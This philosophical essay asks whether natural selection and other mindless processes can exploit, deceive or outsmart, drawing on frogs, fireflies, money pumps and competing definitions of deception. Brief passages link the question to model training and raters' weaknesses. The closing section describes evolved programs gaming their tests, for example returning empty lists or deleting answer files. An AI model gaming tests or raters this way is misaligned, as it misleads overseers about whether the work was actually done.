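Biologists had by then tested eight species or populations, and females clearly preferred chucks in only two of them, the two whose males make chucks. Ron concluded that the chuck and the preference had evolved together. This could happen if, for instance, females who liked chucks had sons who made chucks, so that each trait helped the other spread.

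His evidence has gaps too. In one population without chucks, 15 of 22 females chose them, which might be a real preference that the test was too small to confirm. He had data on females from only about half the species in the group, and when he filled in the rest at random, he could not determine whether the group's common ancestor had the preference. He also allows that the preference may have come first within the túngara frog's own branch of the family.

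*The mystery of language evolution* (Hauser, Yang and colleagues, 2014) treats the question as resolved by the ear measurements, which show that the tuning existed for millions of years before the chuck. Ryan co-wrote the paper, and its account of the frogs does not mention Ron's experiments. The measurements seem to me too weak for that conclusion, because a female can hear a sound well without liking it. The *E. randi* females avoided the chuck even though it added to what they heard. Ron also found that the call of *E. coloradorum* fits that species' hearing better than the túngara frog's whine and chuck fit its own, although he measured *E. coloradorum* calls that included an optional high-pitched ending. Nobody has found the preference in the brain. *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* reports no stronger response to chucks in any of eleven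 regions, though half an hour of continuous calls may have hidden a difference.

Studies of animals other than this frog also support the general idea. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* mentions guppies, whose males have red spots and whose females look for red fruit, and other fish whose males have yellow bands on their tails and whose females hunt yellow worms. Ryan told Sridhar that he and a colleague had reviewed a couple of hundred studies that supported such ideas. But evidence about whether the preference or the trait came first is much rarer. In 2008 Ron knew of only three other cases in which biologists had used a family tree to show that the preference came first.

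In all these cases the exploiter is a male animal, and the biologists' term requires nothing of his mind, only that his signal spread because females already responded to signals of that kind. The females need not lose by responding. Hauser and colleagues say that túngara females benefit from choosing larger males, who fertilise more eggs, so the males' signalling looks more like making use of a feature than profiting from a weakness. If Ron is right about the chuck, the males still make use of the females' preference every night, and only the claim about its history is wrong.

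Only the biologists exploited the frogs on purpose. Ryan said that after 1990 his group set out to see how they could "exploit the female's sensory system", and that they found many artificial sounds that would have made males more attractive.

### A customer who pays in circles

Suppose a customer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what he has for something he prefers. If he has A, he will pay 1 for C, then 1 for B, then 1 to get A back. He wanted each of the three swaps, but he now has what he started with and is 3 poorer. Philosophers call such a person a money pump.

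He loses money even if nobody is trying to take it. Suppose a machine offers him one of the other two goods at random. Whatever he has, he prefers exactly one of the other two, so he accepts half the offers and loses 0.5 per offer on average. The machine is not adapted to him and would make the same offers to anybody.

Now replace the machine with eight vendors, and give each of them an identical customer who starts with A. Each vendor follows a fixed rule that determines what to offer a customer who has A, one who has B and one who has C. There are two possible offers in each case, which makes eight possible rules, one for each vendor. If a customer refuses an offer, he still has the same good, so the vendor makes the same offer again and never sells him anything more. Only one rule is right in all three cases. Over ten offers it collects 10, and none of the others collects more than 2.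 (The random machine would collect 5 on average, which is better than seven of the eight vendors.)

New vendors then replace the old ones and copy their rules in proportion to what each rule collected. The total collected is 14, so the right rule's share of vendors rises from 1/8 to 10/14, or about 71%. After another round it is 100/106, or about 94%.

| Where the rule first goes wrong | Number of rules | Takings per vendor | Combined share after one round | Combined share after two rounds |
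|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the customer has A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When he has C | 2 | 1 | 2/14 | 2/106 |
| When he has B | 1 | 2 | 2/14 | 4/106 |
| Nowhere | 1 | 10 | 10/14 | 100/106 |

None of these vendors understands the customer. A vendor who did could work out the right offers in advance and collect 10 in the first round, without any copying. She would also cope better with change. Suppose the customers' preferences reverse, so that they now prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. Vendors whose rules offered B to a customer with A collected nothing in the first round and left no copies, so all the surviving vendors offer him C. He refuses, and they collect nothing. The vendor who understands would try B after the first refusal, and even if she had to discover each reversed preference separately, she would collect 7 from ten offers. A mindless rule could do as well if it included switching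 goods after a refusal, so flexibility suggests understanding but doesn't prove it.

The customer's preferences make him exploitable throughout, and would do so even if he never met a vendor. In the first round, one vendor profits from his weakness only by luck, like the first firefly to give a false flash, so it would be odd to say that she exploits him. By the second round, most vendors have the right rule because it took money from customers like him, so taking their money is now the rule's function. That seems enough to say that these vendors exploit his weakness, as people say that a program exploits a bug, although only the vendor who understands him does so on purpose.

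If Ferguson is right, she may also be the only one who takes unfair advantage of him. But a vendor who keeps making money by trading the same three goods in a cycle perhaps ought to suspect something.

### Who benefits

The vendors get the money, and the successful rule gets more copies, if that counts as a benefit to a rule, but the copying process gets nothing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exploitation differs from other wrongs in that the exploiter must gain something. Doctors who insult their medical students abuse them but don't exploit them, because nobody gains from the insults. If interns work long hours for low pay, the hospitals or the patients do gain, so the interns can reasonably complain of exploitation. The gain can be smaller than the exploiter's unforeseen costs. The entry leaves open whether exploitation requires any actual gain. If a sweatshop's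 product turns out to be worthless, perhaps the owner still exploited his workers because he meant to profit from them. The copying process could not count as exploiting on that basis, because it did not mean to do anything.

The average vendor's income rises from 1.75 in the first round to about 7.6 in the second and about 9.5 in the third. This gain goes to the vendors, not to the copying process. If every customer came to his senses, the vendors would be poorer, but the process would be no worse off, because nothing is good or bad for it.

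The entry makes a similar point about structural exploitation. Social institutions can make one group vulnerable and let another profit, but it does not follow that the institutions themselves profit, a claim the entry calls "less plausible". Likewise, natural selection may have made chucks common among túngara frogs, but the males profited by getting matings, and natural selection did not.

Some definitions of exploitation don't require the exploiter to benefit. *Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019) defines deception partly in terms of exploitation, meaning drawing out a response that would be beneficial in a different kind of situation, whether or not the sender gains or intends anything. This definition still requires a sender, so it doesn't cover natural selection, which sends no signals.

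### The river test

To keep "evolution exploits the frog's hearing" literally true, one could drop the requirement of benefit and say that a process exploits a flaw if its results depend on the flaw. The copying process would then qualify, because the winning rule would not have collected 10 from customers with orderly preferences. Natural selection would too, if chucks spread because of how females already heard.

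A river cuts its valley along a band of weak rock, and if the band had been somewhere else, the valley would have been there too. People reasonably say that rivers exploit weak rock, meaning that it wears away first. If that is all "exploit" means, almost any process exploits something.

Dependence is too weak a condition for exploitation, even between people. Jon Elster imagined two groups of equal size and wealth that never trade. One has a puritan religion and works hard only because it can see the lazy group next door and mistakenly believes it damned. The lazy group avoids hard work because it wrongly thinks that this is what makes the puritans so grim. The lazy group would be better off without the puritans, who would be worse off without the lazy group. Yet it seems wrong to say that the puritans are exploiting their neighbours, since they only see them.

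Requiring intent would exclude the river, but also the anglerfish, the male frogs and the vendors with the copied rule. Requiring a history of selection looks more promising. Rivers do not qualify on Millikan's theory, because they are not copied from earlier rivers. It is less clear whether they qualify on Garson's theory, which also counts things that outlast their rivals. A stream on weak rock can cut backwards into the hillside until it captures the upper waters of a neighbouring stream, which then shrinks. Such streams are rivals in much the same way as pebbles in surf, so cutting through weak rock might be a function of the streams that survive.

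On either theory, the requirement of benefit excludes the river, because the river has no good of its own for the weak rock to serve. A stream that captures its neighbour's water becomes larger but is no better off, whereas an anglerfish that catches nothing starves. When people say that a dam is bad for a river, they usually mean that it is bad for the fish or for people downstream. A thing can be exploited without losing anything, as a seam of coal is by miners, so the fact that the rock loses nothing would not exclude the river.

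Natural selection lacks this too, and so does a training process whose results depend on its raters' weaknesses. People who prefer the thinner definition can still say that natural selection exploits the frog's hearing, but only in the sense that a river exploits weak rock.

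## What tricking and deceiving require

An animal can exploit another without misleading it. A male frog's chuck may simply please the female, who finds a real male of her own species when she goes towards it. But a male firefly that flies down to a predator's flash finds the predator instead of the female that such flashes usually lead to. Tricking seems to require a mismatch of this kind, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires. They mostly discuss "deceive" rather than "trick". The words differ slightly, since tricking somebody usually means getting them to do something, while deceiving them does not have to. But whatever stops a mindless thing from deceiving would presumably stop it from tricking too.

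### What the intent is for

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally giving her a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, reject this definition because it excludes much of the deception that biologists find in animals. Fireflies and butterflies mislead other animals but cannot form intentions about what those animals believe. But Fallis and Lewis also point out that requiring intent separates deception from accident.

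Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that the last bus leaves at eleven, when it leaves at ten. He believes her and misses it. If she misremembered the timetable, she misled him but did not deceive him. If she knew the right time and wanted him to miss the bus, she deceived him. Her words, his false belief and the missed bus are the same in both cases, so a definition of deception that leaves out intent must distinguish them in some other way.

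The philosopher Alfred Mele thought that deceiving someone does not require intent. He once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele believed this, but it was false. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives "to cause to believe what is false" as a sense of "deceive", and people say "unless I am deceived" when they mean "unless I am mistaken". Because a person can cause a false belief without intending to, Mele concluded that he had deceived his son unintentionally.

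Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, rejects both the argument and the example. The dictionary's phrase is too broad to be a definition, because someone who adds up a bill wrongly also causes himself to believe something false, and we don't usually say that he deceived himself. As for the keys, Krstić borrows a distinction from J. L. Austin, who imagined two men whose donkeys graze in the same field. One of them decides to shoot his own donkey. If he shoots the other man's donkey thinking it is his, he makes a mistake. If he aims at his own and it moves as he fires, he hits the other by accident. Mele wanted his son to believe that the keys were on the desk, so the son did not come to believe it by accident, but the belief was false by mistake. Krstić thinks that a mistake is a failure, while someone who deceives succeeds at something.

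He seems right about the keys, though people do use Mele's loose sense, as when they say that their memory deceived them. In that sense, fog deceives hikers when it makes a hill look farther away than it is. Natural selection might deceive somebody too, but only because anything that leads to a false belief would. The interesting question is whether a criterion other than intent could exclude the fog and the forgetful neighbour but still include the firefly.

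### What a false flash does to the odds

The predatory fireflies described earlier belong to the genus *Photuris*, and many of the males they lure belong to *Photinus*. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the example in his 2010 book *Signals* and wrote, "I would say that this qualifies as deception, wouldn't you?"

Skyrms wanted his theory to cover even bacteria, so he could not define a misleading signal by the beliefs it causes. He used probabilities instead. A signal carries information about a state of the world if it changes the probability of that state. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, write out his measure of how much:

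I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

Here P(q) is the probability of the state before the signal, and P(q | m) is its probability given the signal. A signal that doubles the probability carries one bit of information about the state. The probabilities are objective because they depend on how often each state occurs with the signal, not on what the male thinks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch of meadow holds a *Photinus* female with probability 0.10, a *Photuris* female with probability 0.05 and neither with probability 0.85. Both kinds of female always answer the male, and nothing else does. The probability of an answering flash is 0.15, and two thirds of answering flashes come from mates.

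| State | Before the flash | After the flash | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 0.10 | 2/3 | log₂(6.67), about 2.7 bits |
| Predator | 0.05 | 1/3 | log₂(6.67), about 2.7 bits |
| Neither | 0.85 | 0 | ruled out |

(With a third of the flashes coming from predators, flying down pays only if a mating is worth more than half of what being eaten costs. The male in the earlier example, who stood to lose three units and gain one, would do better to stay in the air.)

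Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the state that holds or raises the probability of one that doesn't. When a predator flashes, the probability of a mate rises from 0.10 to 2/3 although there is no mate, so the flash is misinformation. It also raises the probability of the true state, a predator, by the same factor. When a real mate flashes, the probability of a predator rises, so her honest flash is misinformation too.

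For misinformation to count as deception, Skyrms also requires that the sender send it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. He measures both benefit and expense against what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth. The predator deceives the male because he would have stayed away if he had known she was the one flashing, so she gains from his ignorance and he loses by it. A real mate doesn't deceive him, since he would have come down anyway if he had known it was her, and she gains nothing from the ambiguity.

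Fallis and Lewis object that Skyrms's basic notion of misinformation is mistaken. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. The probabilities that the ball is under each cup go from one third each to one half, one half and zero. If the ball is actually under the first cup, you now give a higher probability to the false state in which it is under the second. So you have received misinformation in Skyrms's sense, although you have only learned where the ball isn't. They also describe two pieces of evidence that each count as misleading on his definition but together raise the probability of the truth and lower the probability of every alternative.

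Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, counting the true state as 1 and the others as 0. When a predator is in the grass, the score before the flash is 0.10² + 0.95² + 0.85², or 1.635. After the flash it is (2/3)² + (2/3)², or 0.889. The flash nearly halves the error because it rules out empty grass, a false state that had been the most likely one. They conclude that the flash does not mislead and is not deceptive, though they allow that the predator is being sneaky.

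They think the flash was misleading when the mimicry was new. If only one *Photuris* female in fifty then gave the flash, it would have raised the probability of a mate to 0.99 and lowered that of a predator to 0.01, so a predator's flash would have increased the error from 1.635 to about 1.96. On these numbers, the flash stops being misleading once about a fifth of the predators give it. With the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability of the true state, it stops at about a tenth. Between a tenth and a fifth, the flash is misleading by the first measure but not by the second. Birch complains that such rules often give different results in realistic cases, that nobody has settled which is correct, and that it is unclear how a biologist in the field would apply one.

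If deception also needs a history of selection, the test has the stranger consequence that *Photuris* females would have been deceivers only for a while. Their first false flashes misled males but had no function yet, and by this test the established flash, which does have a function, no longer misleads anyone.

A human example shows what has gone wrong. Suppose one in three people who telephone claiming to be from the bank is a thief, and the other numbers are as in the meadow. A thief's call makes it more likely both that the bank is calling and that a thief is, and it rules out the most probable state, in which neither is calling. The call therefore improves the odds a statistician would give. The thief has still plainly deceived a customer who believes him and reads out his password, because what matters is the customer's false belief, not those odds. If the firefly deceives the male,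 the reason probably also lies in how he responds, since he flies down to the predator just as he would to a mate.

### Gain or function

In Skyrms's definition, benefit to the sender distinguishes deception from accident, as intent does in the traditional definition. If a sender regularly gains from misleading others, selection or learning will tend to preserve the signal because it misleads. The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki also require benefit to the sender, but not harm to the receiver. On their definition, an animal deceives another if the other responds to its signal in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is not the case.

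Birch points out that almost any signal could mean something false. Running away on hearing an alarm call would be appropriate if the call meant that a truck full of poachers was coming. So the definition, taken literally, counts every alarm call that benefits the caller as deceptive whenever there is no such truck.

Requiring that the sender benefit, as Skyrms measures benefit, also does little to rule out accidents. In one of the games that Fallis and Lewis describe, a female gets a payoff of 4 from a misleading signal and would have got nothing if the male had known the truth, so she has benefited in Skyrms's sense. But her signals in that situation bring her 4.5 on average, and a signal that misled nobody would have brought her 12. Selection would therefore make the misleading signal rarer, and she may send it only by chance. Fallis and Lewis still think that deception requires benefit,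 but the benefit must help to explain why the signal is sent.

Artiga and Paternotte do not require the deceiver to benefit. They argue that people tell lies with every combination of gain and loss, including white lies that leave the liar worse off and help the listener. On their definition, a state is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation in somebody and does cause it. They use the historical notion of function, so selection must have favoured the trait because it misinformed. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms the others. But selection favoured such calls because there often was a predator, so misinforming is not their function and the monkey has only made a mistake. The definition also explains why deceivers usually benefit, since traits mostly acquire functions by helping the animals that have them.

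Unlike Skyrms's definition, this one does not require a signal. One fish in Lake Malawi lies still as if dead and attacks the small scavengers that come to feed on it. The sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, looks like seaweed. It would be odd to say that either is sending a signal, especially since the sea dragon does best when other animals don't notice it.

Birch objects that the definition counts animals as deceivers when they are doing their best with few signals. Suppose some monkeys have one alarm call for both leopards and eagles. When a leopard comes, the call raises the probability of both a leopard and an eagle. This puts the hearers in a state that is misinformative in Skyrms's sense, and selection favoured the call because it produces that state. The definition therefore makes the call deceptive, though nobody would think it is. Birch calls this an information bottleneck.

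One reply uses the distinction between selection for a trait and selection of it, which Sober defended against Fodor. Selection favoured the call because it warned monkeys of the predator that was present. The call also made them wary of the other predator, but this was a side effect, and they would have done better without it. The predatory firefly's flash is different, because selection favoured it for its misinformative effect, which is to make the male respond as if to a mate. So the functional definition may only need to specify more carefully which of a state's features gave it its function.

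Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, reply differently. They now say that the victim must end up in a state with false content, meaning one that misrepresents the world. The monkeys' alarm call causes no such state and at most leaves out part of the truth. Artiga and Paternotte also treat deception as a kind of mimicry. A trait is deceptive if its function is to partly copy some model and thereby put the victim in the same state the model would, but with false content. The stick insect's body has the function of making a bird represent a twig when there is none. Monarch and viceroy butterflies resemble each other and both taste bad, so a bird that avoids either has no false idea about the taste. Their resemblance is mimicry without deception. A lie also counts as deception, as a copy of what an honest speaker would say.

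This deals with the bottleneck but depends on a theory of what an insect's states are about. If the male firefly's state means "a mate or a predator", it is true when a predator flashes, so the predator has not deceived him. Artiga and Paternotte accept that a suitable theory of content must avoid this result. Fodor's frog raises the same difficulty. If the function of the frog's snapping is to catch specks, nothing has gone wrong inside the frog when it snaps at a pellet. Likewise, if the male firefly's state is only about flashes with a certain timing, nothing has gone wrong inside him when he responds to a predator.

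### Birch's asymmetry

Birch avoids the question of content by asking why the receiver responds as it does. On his definition, a signal sent in some state of the world is deceptive if and only if it meets four conditions:

- (a) The signal draws some behaviour from the receiver.
- (b) It does so not because that behaviour benefits receivers in the actual state, but because the behaviour benefits them in another state, whose probability the signal raises.
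- (c) The signal is part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that can pass down the generations.
- (d) Selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that come from receivers' behaving in this way in the actual state.

The *Photuris* female meets all four conditions. Her flash brings the male down. Males fly down to such flashes because doing so led their ancestors to mates, not because it led some of them to predators. Earlier predators gave the same flash, and the habit lasted because males came. The monkeys' alarm call fails condition (b), because running from it has saved monkeys from both leopards and eagles. They don't respond in one state only because responding helps them in another. Birch calls this difference an explanatory asymmetry.

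His definition doesn't require the receiver to suffer or the sender to gain, so an animal can deceive another for the other's benefit. Artiga and Paternotte found no real example of this and had to invent some. Birch offers the southern pied babbler, a Kalahari bird that lives in family groups. Adults purr when they bring food, and by the age of two weeks the nestlings associate the call with being fed. They beg more at the sound when they are hungry, and they learn the association faster if researchers play recordings of the call at feeding times. Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr without food, notably in the minutes after an alarm call. The young birds move away from the predator as they come to the adult.

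On Birch's view, the fledglings come to the call because doing so used to get them fed, but this time it gets them out of danger. So the call is both deceptive and good for them. He is more cautious about calling it altruistic, because nobody has shown that calling harms the adult, though calling near a predator may well be risky.

Condition (b) is less secure here than Birch suggests. The experiments show that fledglings learn to connect the call with food, but selection may have helped shape how readily they learn this and how promptly they come. If young birds that ignored the call after an alarm were often caught, then selection has favoured coming when a predator is present, and the asymmetry disappears. The more such a trick benefits its victims, the more likely selection is to favour their cooperation, and the call may then stop being a trick. Birch expects cases like this to be rare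 and thinks they need a receiver with much less experience than the sender.

### People who deceive without meaning to

Krstić applies the functional definition to human beings. On his view, a person deceives someone if her behaviour has the function of misleading and misleads for that reason, whether or not she intends it to. He distinguishes the function of the behaviour from its result. The function of the *Photuris* female's flash is to mislead males, and the result is that she gets food. She doesn't need to know that males take her for a mate. It is enough that food comes down when she flashes.

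Krstić thinks some people have engaged in deception without intending to. His example is women in Renaissance Venice who put belladonna extract in their eyes to widen their pupils, which people thought beautiful. Modern research has found that pupils widen most when people look at someone they find sexually attractive. Krstić infers that the drops worked by giving men a false impression, below the level of awareness, that the woman was attracted to them. The women only wanted to look beautiful, and they couldn't have intended to give this impression because they didn't know the drops had that effect.

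If this example held up, it would show that even humans can deceive without intent. But it requires that the drops gave men a false impression and that the practice lasted because of that impression. Perhaps the men simply liked large pupils, as female frogs may simply like chucks, in which case the drops exploited their taste without misleading them. Even if both conditions were met, many people would call the women's eyes deceptive but hesitate to say that the women deceived anyone.

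Krstić's idea of function causes a further problem for his definition of deception. Following Garson, he counts only a thing's most immediate effect as its function. By that standard, the flash's function would seem to be giving out light, and misleading the male would be only a result. The definition works better with a theory that lets functions include more distant effects.

The definitions agree more than these disputes suggest. The table applies them to five cases. "Accuracy" is Fallis and Lewis's test combined with the requirement that the sender benefits, "function" is the definition that Artiga and Paternotte began with and Krstić largely shares, "asymmetry" is Birch's four conditions, and "mimicry" is Artiga and Paternotte's later definition.

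| Case | Skyrms | Searcy and Nowicki | Accuracy | Function | Asymmetry | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An established *Photuris* flash | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A monkey takes a bush for a leopard and calls | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| One alarm call for two predators | No | Yes, taken literally | No | Yes, with Skyrms's misinformation | No | No |
| A stick insect's shape | Only if it is a signal | Only if it is a signal | Only if it is a signal | Yes | Only if it is a signal | Yes |
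| A babbler's purr after an alarm | No, the young benefit | If benefit to relatives counts | Depends how often purring means food | Yes | Yes, if Birch is right about its history | Yes |

Birch's definition classifies signals most naturally and requires the fewest assumptions about what insects represent. It also extends easily to the stick insect. Birds pass over twig-shaped things because most are twigs and not worth pecking, and selection has kept the insect's shape because birds pass over it too.

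### Natural selection as a deceiver

Natural selection doesn't satisfy any of these definitions, even though none of them requires the deceiver to have a mind.

Skyrms, Searcy and Nowicki, Fallis and Lewis, and Birch all require a sender. In the games that Skyrms studies, the sender observes which state holds and then gives a signal. The *Photuris* female does something similar when she sees a male's flash and answers it. Natural selection neither sees the flash nor answers it. If natural selection counted as the sender of her flash because it produced that flash, it would also be the sender of the male's flash, the real mate's answer and every other evolved signal, honest or not.

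A strategy is a little easier to find for natural selection. Birch describes strategies as rules of the form "in this context, do that", and one could write natural selection as such a rule: when one variant reproduces more than another, make the first more common. But nothing inherits that rule. Condition (d) also requires that selection maintained the strategy because of the payoffs from receivers' behaviour. Selection maintained the false flash in this way, but it did not maintain natural selection over some other process that would have left males alone.

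Under the functional definition, natural selection would deceive males only if it had the function of misleading them, and it has no function. The mimicry definition also requires the deceiver's trait to copy a model. The flash partly copies another flash, but natural selection is not a copy of anything the male might meet.

The best argument for calling natural selection a deceiver is an analogy with a forger. A forged banknote's function is to mislead shopkeepers, but we say that the forger deceives them, even if he never meets them and somebody else spends the note. The deceiver seems to be the maker of the false thing. Natural selection made the false flash, so perhaps it deceives the males.

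A forger deceives people because he makes fake banknotes in order to mislead them. His printing press also makes the notes, but it deceives nobody. Natural selection is more like the press than the forger, since it had no purpose in producing the flash. The press at least has a function, which the forger gave it, and natural selection doesn't have one.

In these definitions, natural selection explains why the false flash is not an accident, just as intent explains why the lie about the bus was not. That does not make natural selection the deceiver, because what explains a deception need not itself deceive. If a man lies because he was brought up to, his upbringing explains the lie, but he is the one who tells it. It may be tempting to treat natural selection as the deceiver because, in the human case, the intent that explains the lie is the liar's own.

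Gradient descent fails in the same way because it only changes a model's weights, and the model produces the answers that raters read. Whether the model meets a functional definition of deception is a separate question.

### A technical term and an everyday word

Somebody might accept all this and still deny that the firefly tricks the male. Biologists can define "deception" as they like, but their definition doesn't make fireflies deceptive in the everyday sense. Similarly, physicists say an electron has spin without thinking it turns like a top.

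Birch would largely agree. He treats biological deception as a term of art and gives little weight to everyday intuitions about the word. He thinks biologists should have some reason for borrowing the word, but that a definition should mainly help them find things out and should cover the cases they regard as central. He compares it with altruism. Some ants dying of disease leave the colony and die alone, which protects the others from infection. Biologists call this altruistic because selection has maintained it for its benefits to others, despite the disadvantage to the ant, and they don't mean that the ant is kind. If "deceive" works the same way, "the firefly deceives the male" can be true without her tricking him in the everyday sense.

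Artiga and Paternotte want one account of deception that covers both fireflies and people, for three reasons. First, adaptations look designed, as intentional behaviour does, and researchers already use the same models for both. Second, biologists draw on their intuitions about human deception when they decide which animals deceive. Third, it is often hard to tell whether a case of deception is intentional.

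The first two reasons are weak, because they would be just as true if talk of deceptive fireflies were an extended metaphor. The last is better. Krstić describes a low-ranking vervet monkey called Kitui, who gave leopard alarms when a strange male tried to join his group. The others ran for the trees and the stranger stayed out. The researchers who reported this were inclined to think Kitui intended to deceive, but it is hard to be sure. Most people would say he tricked the stranger without first finding out whether he intended to, which suggests that they don't treat intent as essential, though they may just be assuming it.

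The way Artiga and Paternotte unite the two kinds of deception also raises a difficulty. They say that a firefly's flash gets its function from selection and that a lie can get its function from the liar's intention. A critic could reply that this only joins two definitions with an "or", so that something is deceptive if selection favoured it for misleading or if somebody meant it to mislead. The traditional definition would remain nearly unchanged as the half that applies to people.

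Still, the two halves share more than a name, and they may have more in common than an electron's spin has with a top's. The woman who lied about the bus said eleven because it would mislead her neighbour. If she had only misremembered, misleading him would not explain why she said it. *Photuris* females give the false flash because it misleads males. In both cases the misleading helps explain the behaviour, which is not true of the fog or of Mele and the keys.

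In everyday use, "trick" still implies intent when its subject is a person. "You tricked me" is an accusation, and the speaker will normally withdraw it on learning that the other person didn't mean to. The remark about the firefly doesn't accuse her of anything, so people don't withdraw it on learning that she has no intentions.

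## What outsmarting requires

People who say that bacteria outsmarted a drug may mean only that the bacteria survived it. But the word usually implies a particular way of winning, just as "outrun" implies running faster. Outsmarting someone seems to require winning because of better thinking. A chess player who wins because her opponent fainted has not outsmarted him, even if she is a much better player.

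Tricking may require less than outsmarting. If fireflies give a false flash because it misleads males, that may be enough for them to trick the males, however little they think. But a trait can have the function of defeating an enemy without making its owner smart. A tortoise doesn't outsmart the predators its shell defeats. Outlasting or surprising an opponent isn't enough for outsmarting either, since a garrison can outlast an enemy by having more grain, and dice can surprise a gambler.

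### A chess program, a lucky guesser and a pathogen

Suppose a chess program gives up a rook because it has searched the possible replies and found that taking the rook allows checkmate in four moves. Its opponent takes the rook and loses. *Optimisation* classes this kind of search through future moves as a predictive process, using the simpler game of Connect Four as its example. The search does the job that thinking does for a human player, so it seems fair to say that the program outsmarted its opponent. Some people would deny that the program thinks, because it isn't conscious or doesn't understand chess. A standard that required consciousness or understanding would exclude natural selection at once, so the looser standard gives natural selection a better chance of qualifying.

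Suppose 1,024 people bet on ten tosses of a coin, and each bets on a different sequence. One of them is bound to get all ten right. He only guessed, though he may look as if he has outsmarted the bookmaker. Now suppose a swindler sends each of 1,024 investors a different set of forecasts of whether a share will rise or fall on each of ten days, then asks for money from the one whose forecasts all came true. The forecasts took no skill, but the swindler outsmarts that investor because he planned for somebody to receive a perfect set.

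Bacteria that become resistant to a drug survive it without outsmarting anybody. They are like the bettors, except that there is no swindler. The resistant cells already happened to carry the right variant, and nobody had arranged for the population to include them.

### Orgel's second rule

Biologists have a saying that "evolution is cleverer than you are", which they call Orgel's second rule after the chemist Leslie Orgel. Dennett credits Francis Crick with the name in a passage from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that the blogger DBx (2026) quotes. Dennett applies the rule to biologists who take some feature of an organism for bad design and later discover that they had underestimated it.

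*Leslie E. Orgel* (Dunitz and Joyce, 2013), a memoir of the chemist, traces his rules to experiments like one he did with Sol Spiegelman. They copied a virus's RNA in test tubes containing a chemical that interferes with copying. The original molecules could not replicate when the chemical's concentration was 60 micromolar. The evolved ones replicated readily at 100 micromolar, and by then they needed the chemical to replicate at their best. Nothing in the tube could think, but an experimenter trying to produce resistance might well not have expected dependence too.

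According to the memoir, the rule means that the course of evolution is hard to predict, "let alone outwit", and that evolution is a better designer than any intelligent one. The point about prediction is useful because if a biologist can't see how a trait could have evolved, that is weak evidence that it didn't. But being hard to predict doesn't make evolution clever, since the weather is hard to predict too.

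The claim about design compares results and holds only some of the time. A contributor to the website Edge notes that some traits persist even though their owners reproduce less because of them. *The Wonder of Evolution*, an essay on an online forum, goes further and calls it "a wholly unnecessary miracle" for evolution to work well.

Dunitz and Joyce add that when an attempt to evolve a molecule in the laboratory goes wrong, researchers often explain it by saying, "You get what you select for." They think anyone as clever as evolution would always know how to select for what he wanted. I think they draw the wrong lesson. The experimenter fails because he wants one thing and his procedure favours another. Natural selection can't fail in that way because it doesn't want anything, so avoiding such failures doesn't show greater skill.

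### Competence without comprehension

Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" describes such cases better. In 1868 a critic of Darwin named MacKenzie called it absurd that, on Darwin's theory, someone could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) accepts the description but thinks Darwin was right. He sees the same idea in Alan Turing's work on computing, which showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

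One of Dennett's examples is the cuckoo chick, which gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, but the chick doesn't need to know it. Another is the caddis fly larva, which builds a sieve that catches food much as a lobster trap catches lobsters. The makers of lobster traps understood most of the reasons for their design, but Dennett says that nothing represents the reasons for the sieve, either in the larva's brain or in the process of natural selection. In a later passage quoted in *natural selection and Direct Instruction* (2017), he calls natural selection itself highly competent "without a shred of comprehension".

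So according to the phrase, natural selection succeeds but lacks what outsmarting seems to require. This doesn't settle whether a particular product of selection comprehends, since people are products of selection too. Dennett also thinks comprehension comes in degrees. He writes that as a device becomes more competent, the claim that it has no comprehension at all becomes less persuasive.

### Programs that passed the wrong test

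Researchers also evolve computer programs. They copy programs with random changes, score the copies, and let the high scorers leave more copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of such experiments that had surprising results. It describes evolution as "outsmarting" researchers, but puts the word in quotation marks and notes that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity.

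GenProg is a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. The more tests a candidate passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. In one account, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The researchers hadn't thought of an empty list, and neither had GenProg, which selected candidates by counting the tests they passed.

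In other experiments, candidates scored higher the closer their output came to an ideal answer stored in text files. Suddenly many candidates had perfect scores, although they plainly didn't work. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring function gave full marks when the files were missing. Selection doesn't explain the deletion, even though it looks like cheating, because the candidate's rivals got perfect scores too, so it gained no advantage over them.

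A 1997 tournament at the University of Texas produced a better imitation of cunning. Students entered programs that played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, opened with a move very far away. The other programs expanded their record of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Networks that made such moves won often, so selection favoured them. A student who had thought of this tactic would have outsmarted the class. But the network only received a description of the board and returned a move, so it presumably had no information about its opponents' memory.

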